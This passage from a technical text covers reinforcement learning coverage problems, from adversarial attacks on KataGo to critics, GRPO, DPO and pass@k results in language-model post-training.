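In the corridor with the unopened door, bootstrapping would carry a wrong value into the training targets of other positions. Using final game results as labels keeps a wrong value for a ring out of other positions' main training targets, but the network still has to estimate the ring's value by generalising. During play, search carries any error in that estimate back to earlier decisions.

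The game results used as training labels also come from KataGo playing itself. If KataGo misjudges a vulnerable ring as safe, neither side attacks it, and its owner may go on to win. The label is then correct for that game but misleading for games against an opponent who would capture the ring. The value output evaluates positions as if KataGo were playing both sides, which is no longer true when an adversary plays one of them.

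A rough concentrability coefficient compares how often a type of position occurs against the adversary with how often it occurs in self-play. If endangered rings appear in 0.1 percent of self-play games and in nearly every game against the adversary, the ratio is about 1,000. Raising their share of self-play games to 0.3 percent lowers the ratio to about 330. But it can remain far higher for one kind of ring, which is enough for an adversary if that kind works.

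More labels per game would not necessarily help. According to the release notes of KataGo (2025), self-play now also records the search's estimate for every move it examined, though the networks don't yet learn from these records. The records would provide labels for moves that KataGo didn't play, the kind of information that helped passive Atari agents most. But when the search misjudges a ring, the labels it produces could be wrong too.

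Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, whose games might include the positions KataGo avoids. They also want faster ways to find attacks, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence over their nine rounds.

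## Language models trained on their own answers

Like KataGo, a language model that practises on mathematics problems generates its own training examples, and a check of the final result supplies the label. KataGo starts from random play, but the language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human text. This first stage, called pre-training, largely determines which answers the model will try. Reinforcement learning comes later, in post-training.

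### Text as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Each action appends its token to the text, so transitions are deterministic. The reward often comes only at the end, for instance 1 if the final answer passes an automatic check and 0 if not. With this reward and no discounting, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will complete it correctly.

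A critic is a second network that estimates the value, or expected reward, after every token. Suppose the model completes a partial solution correctly 60 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time after it adds a wrong minus sign as the next token. The advantage of that token is the change it makes to the expected reward, here −0.5, so training makes it less likely.

Each state contains the whole text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state, and the possible texts form a tree. The critic trains on answers the model wrote, which follow only the branches the model tends to take. If the model almost never begins with a certain substitution, the critic extrapolates the value of that opening from other texts. Even a correct value measures the current model's chance of success, so it may be low for a method that works but that the model can't yet carry out.

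### The coverage profile

In a tree, the concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to a whole answer, so a single answer the model never writes can make it infinite. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a more forgiving measure, the coverage profile. For a comparison policy $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$ it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

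where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ an answer. This is the share of the comparison policy's answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write, so lower is better. If the model is at most 50 times less likely to write them on 95 percent of prompts and a million times less likely on the rest, the concentrability coefficient is a million, but $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is only 0.05.

The number $N$ comes from best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model is $N$ times less likely than the comparison policy to write a good answer, it needs about $N$ attempts to have a similar chance. Chen and colleagues prove that when the number of samples is proportional to $N$, best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy by on the order of $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, and that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient.

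If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $N$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^N$.

| Chance per answer | 16 samples | 256 samples | 4,096 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | 98% | about 3,000 |
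| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 34% | about 30,000 |

Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to its training text. Apart from a constant, this is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$, where $\pi$ is now the distribution of the data. The coverage profile is the share of answers for which $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ is at least $\log N$, so a model can have low cross-entropy and still cover some answers poorly. Suppose one model gives every good answer a probability 7.4 times too low (a log ratio of 2). Another is perfect on 90 percent of prompts, but its probabilities for good answers are 22,000 times too low on the rest (a log ratio of 10). The averages are 2 and 1, so the second model has the lower loss. Yet if there are no other correct answers, the first model has a 99 percent chance of answering any given prompt correctly at least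 once in 32 samples, while the second will probably still fail on a tenth of prompts after 1,000.

Cross-entropy can also look bad when coverage is good. If one kind of answer makes up 1 percent of the data, a set of 50 examples has a 60 percent chance of containing none. A model that gives that kind of answer zero probability has infinite cross-entropy, but has lost coverage of only 1 percent of answers. Small errors per token also add up with length. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, cross-entropy grew in proportion to the length of the text, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. During training, cross-entropy kept improving even when coverage got worse, and for large $N$ coverage predicted success better.

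Nobody can compute the coverage profile of ordinary text directly, because the true distribution $\pi$ is unknown. Chen and colleagues instead suggest running a tournament between saved versions of a model and choosing the one for which no other version gives many of the sample texts at least $N$ times as much probability.

### Training a behaviour the base model lacks

The best-of-N theorem doesn't cover what reinforcement learning needs. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by varying how likely a behaviour was before training. In the simpler test, the model had to produce a particular film quotation. If its output contained the quotation, it received a reward minus a penalty for extra text. Otherwise it received nothing.

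The experiment used three versions of each of four models: the original, one fine-tuned to produce a specific quotation more often, and one trained to avoid it. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Boosted | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
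| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

No version that started at 0.00 percent learned anything, including the unmodified version of the largest model, so size didn't make up for missing coverage. The behaviour may still have been possible for these versions, because with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, a sample of this size would contain no success 37 percent of the time. The unmodified Qwen2-7B model made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. Clay and colleagues call the result for the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B a complete failure, though its success rate rose twentyfold.

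They then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that also gave credit for near matches, measured by the number of characters that would have to change. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 percent instead of 10.0 percent, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0 percent instead of 0.71 percent. Both versions of Qwen3-8B that had started at zero stayed at zero.

The second test used one problem from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another language model checked each answer for five steps of the solution to assign partial credit. The success rates over 128 samples were as follows.

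| | Boosted | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues conclude that a detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviours the base model rarely shows. But the unmodified model already solved the problem about five times in 128, so the test shows that partial credit can make a rare success reliable, not that it can teach a model something it never does. The suppressed model's average reward did climb to about 0.6, which is the reward for completing all five steps without the right answer, or for a known near miss that counts one solution twice. Partial credit therefore brought back most of the method. But someone had to write the list of steps for this one problem, and training sets with thousands of problems rarely include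 such lists.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on the starting model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, where they applied reinforcement learning to versions of a model saved during pre-training. Versions that solved more test problems within a given number of attempts did better after reinforcement learning. On a harder set of problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the original 50 billion substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but not the gain.

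### Critics for long chains of reasoning

PPO, the policy-learning algorithm that served as a baseline on Montezuma's Revenge, normally uses a critic to judge each token. It computes the advantage of the token at step $t$ as

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the TD error and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum is the actual return minus the critic's estimate. Smaller values make the advantage less noisy but more dependent on the critic. A common choice is 0.95.

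In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that this recipe failed on long chains of reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. They traced the failure to two errors in the critic.

Developers usually initialize the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers, so it tends to give unfinished ones low scores, with the least complete scoring lowest. When it is used as a critic, its values therefore rise as the text gets longer, regardless of content. Suppose the value rises by 0.001 per token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this adds 0.001 to the advantage of a token with one such step after it, 0.008 with ten steps and 0.020 with a hundred. This bias favors early tokens over late ones, so the language model learns to write shorter answers.

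The second error is in the critic's training targets. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has a weight of $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ in the target for a token 100 steps earlier, and almost none at 1,000 steps. The rest of the target consists of the critic's own estimates, so errors can build up along the chain, as in the combination lock.

The remedies are to train the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning starts, and to use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic while keeping a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy. On AIME problems, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 percent and PPO with both changes scored 41.9 percent. Some reliance on the critic was still useful, since using $\lambda = 1$ for the policy as well reduced the score to 29.4 percent.

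*VAPO* (2025) adds a $\lambda$ that depends on the length $\ell$ of the answer,

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,\ell},$$

which is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The advantage then depends mainly on what happens over the next 5 percent of the answer. Even so, the final reward has a direct weight of only about two billionths at the first token, so early tokens still depend on the critic to carry news of the result. The full system has seven changes to PPO and scored 60 on the AIME, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. Without the critic's preliminary training it scored 11, without the separate $\lambda$ for the critic 33, and without the length rule 45.

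### Comparing sampled answers without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO also discourages the sound steps of a wrong solution.

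Dropping the critic removes the need to value partial texts that are rare in the data. The mean $\bar r$ is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value, and every sampled answer starts from the prompt. But the group may still contain no correct answer, which is the other coverage problem. If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, this happens to 98 percent of groups. Keeping the critic wouldn't help much, because a critic trained only on rewards of zero learns to predict zero, like the value function of an agent that hasn't found the first key in Montezuma's Revenge.

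*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such problems the dead zone. On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent within 16 attempts. The paper's remedy is to start the model partway through a reference solution, giving it just enough of the solution to bring the success rate near a target. Like Go-Explore's second phase, this requires a successful solution to start from. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, instead discards prompts on which all answers fail or all succeed. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this throws away a significant part of the training data.

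In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), models did worse at points in training where a larger share of problems had no correct sample (correlation −0.86). That fits the dead-zone account, but a weaker model would also fail on more problems, so the correlation can't show which causes which.

The evidence on whether a good critic beats no critic is mixed. Yuan and colleagues report 48.8 percent for their corrected PPO and 38.9 percent for GRPO with longer answers allowed. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports averages of 50.9 and 50.0 for the same two methods, each run three times on six mathematics benchmarks.

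Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. A critic makes each update less noisy but can also point it in a slightly wrong direction, and a larger batch averages out only the noise. They approximate the expected agreement between an update and the ideal direction by

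$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}},$$

where $B$ is the number of answers per update, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the agreement that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$ with a critic, and $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$ without one. At 100 answers per update, the agreement is 0.57 with the critic and 0.30 without. At 10,000 it is 0.80 and 0.95, and the two methods are equal at 1,500.

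The experiments broadly followed this pattern. On short mathematics problems, GRPO needed about 250 answers per update to match the PPO version that relied least on its critic, and about 1,000 to overtake the version that relied most on it. For agents taking up to 64 turns in a computer terminal, GRPO needed about 2,000 answers per update to match PPO, though these results come from a single training run for each setting. A critic thus seems most useful when answers are long and impractical to sample in large numbers.

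### Preference data: fixed pairs and fresh samples

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so people or other models compare pairs of answers instead. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

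where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly $\pi$ should stay close to $\pi_0$.

This loss depends only on answers in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the original model gives with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The data compare only the first two, and people prefer the first 73 percent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best fit makes the first answer 2.7 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 achieve this, but so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9. Both models have the same loss, but the second gives the third answer, which nobody has judged, 90 percent of the time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states more generally that DPO's solution can be arbitrary for answers the data don't cover.

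*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and similar offline methods need global coverage, the preference-training counterpart of all-policy coverage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) doesn't need such broad coverage because it samples from the current model and penalizes differences from the original model on those samples. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 for the first solution and 3.2 for the second. Computing it requires fresh samples but no new human judgments. The penalty keeps the model near what it already wrote, but doesn't measure whether the third answer is good.

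Collecting new judgments during training can speed up learning. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that repeatedly samples pairs of answers from the current model, gets them labelled and updates the model. With a large enough batch, each update brings the model closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target's answers better and the next error is smaller. The number of pairs needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ measures the worst coverage at the start. For any method that uses only samples from the original model, it grows as $C/\varepsilon^2$. With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, that is about 460 pairs compared with a million.

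The factor $C$ appears in both because both start with a batch from the original model. Fresh samples can provide corrective feedback only once that first batch contains some useful comparisons. Kim and colleagues also describe a sampler designed to choose informative answers, which avoids the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds. Their proofs assume that the models belong to a simple class and that the labels follow the true preferences, but repeated training on one AI judge's labels can also teach a model that judge's mistakes.

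### New abilities or sharper choices

Reinforcement learning makes models solve more problems on the first attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it extends what a model can do or only makes it more reliable at producing answers it could already produce. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

Sharpening can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and a second problem 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26 to 45 percent, but average pass@64 falls from 86 to 50 percent. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues reported this kind of pattern. According to Clay and colleagues' summary of the study, trained models did better for small $k$, and base models caught up as $k$ increased.

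Later results are consistent with this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

Random rewards can have a similar effect, since they contain no information about which answers are right. When Clay and colleagues trained a mathematics-focused Qwen model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its scores improved, presumably because the answers it already gave most often became more likely and were often correct. The same training reduced another model's accuracy on school-level problems from 86 to about 32 percent.

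But making the base model's likely answers likelier doesn't always reproduce the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 percent with GRPO. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's own distribution gave no consistent improvement. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. These insertions made up about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent by itself.

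The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5 percent of the problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution but often chose wrongly at a few points, and training improved those choices but narrowed the range of answers.

Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning directly after pre-training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level problems. Pass@32 fell only when they had first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, so they attribute the loss of variety to the fine-tuning. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent scored higher with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of 16. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026)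 trained a model with a different objective from GRPO's. That model solved three AIME problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained model had solved, and both of those models assigned a low probability to its correct solutions.

These numbers don't prove that the base model had no chance of success. If it solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, it still has an 85 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row, and language models normally give every possible text a nonzero probability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes a practical standard, that a model's abilities have grown if it solves problems it couldn't solve before with the same large number of attempts. By that standard, raising a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 counts as a new ability when the limit is 256 attempts.

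Training can make such a change if it rewards partial progress. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It then completes the whole solution about six times in a million, so it will almost never receive a reward if only the final answer counts. With partial credit, 30 percent of its first attempts receive a reward for the first step. Once the model gets that step right reliably, far more of its samples go on to attempt the second.
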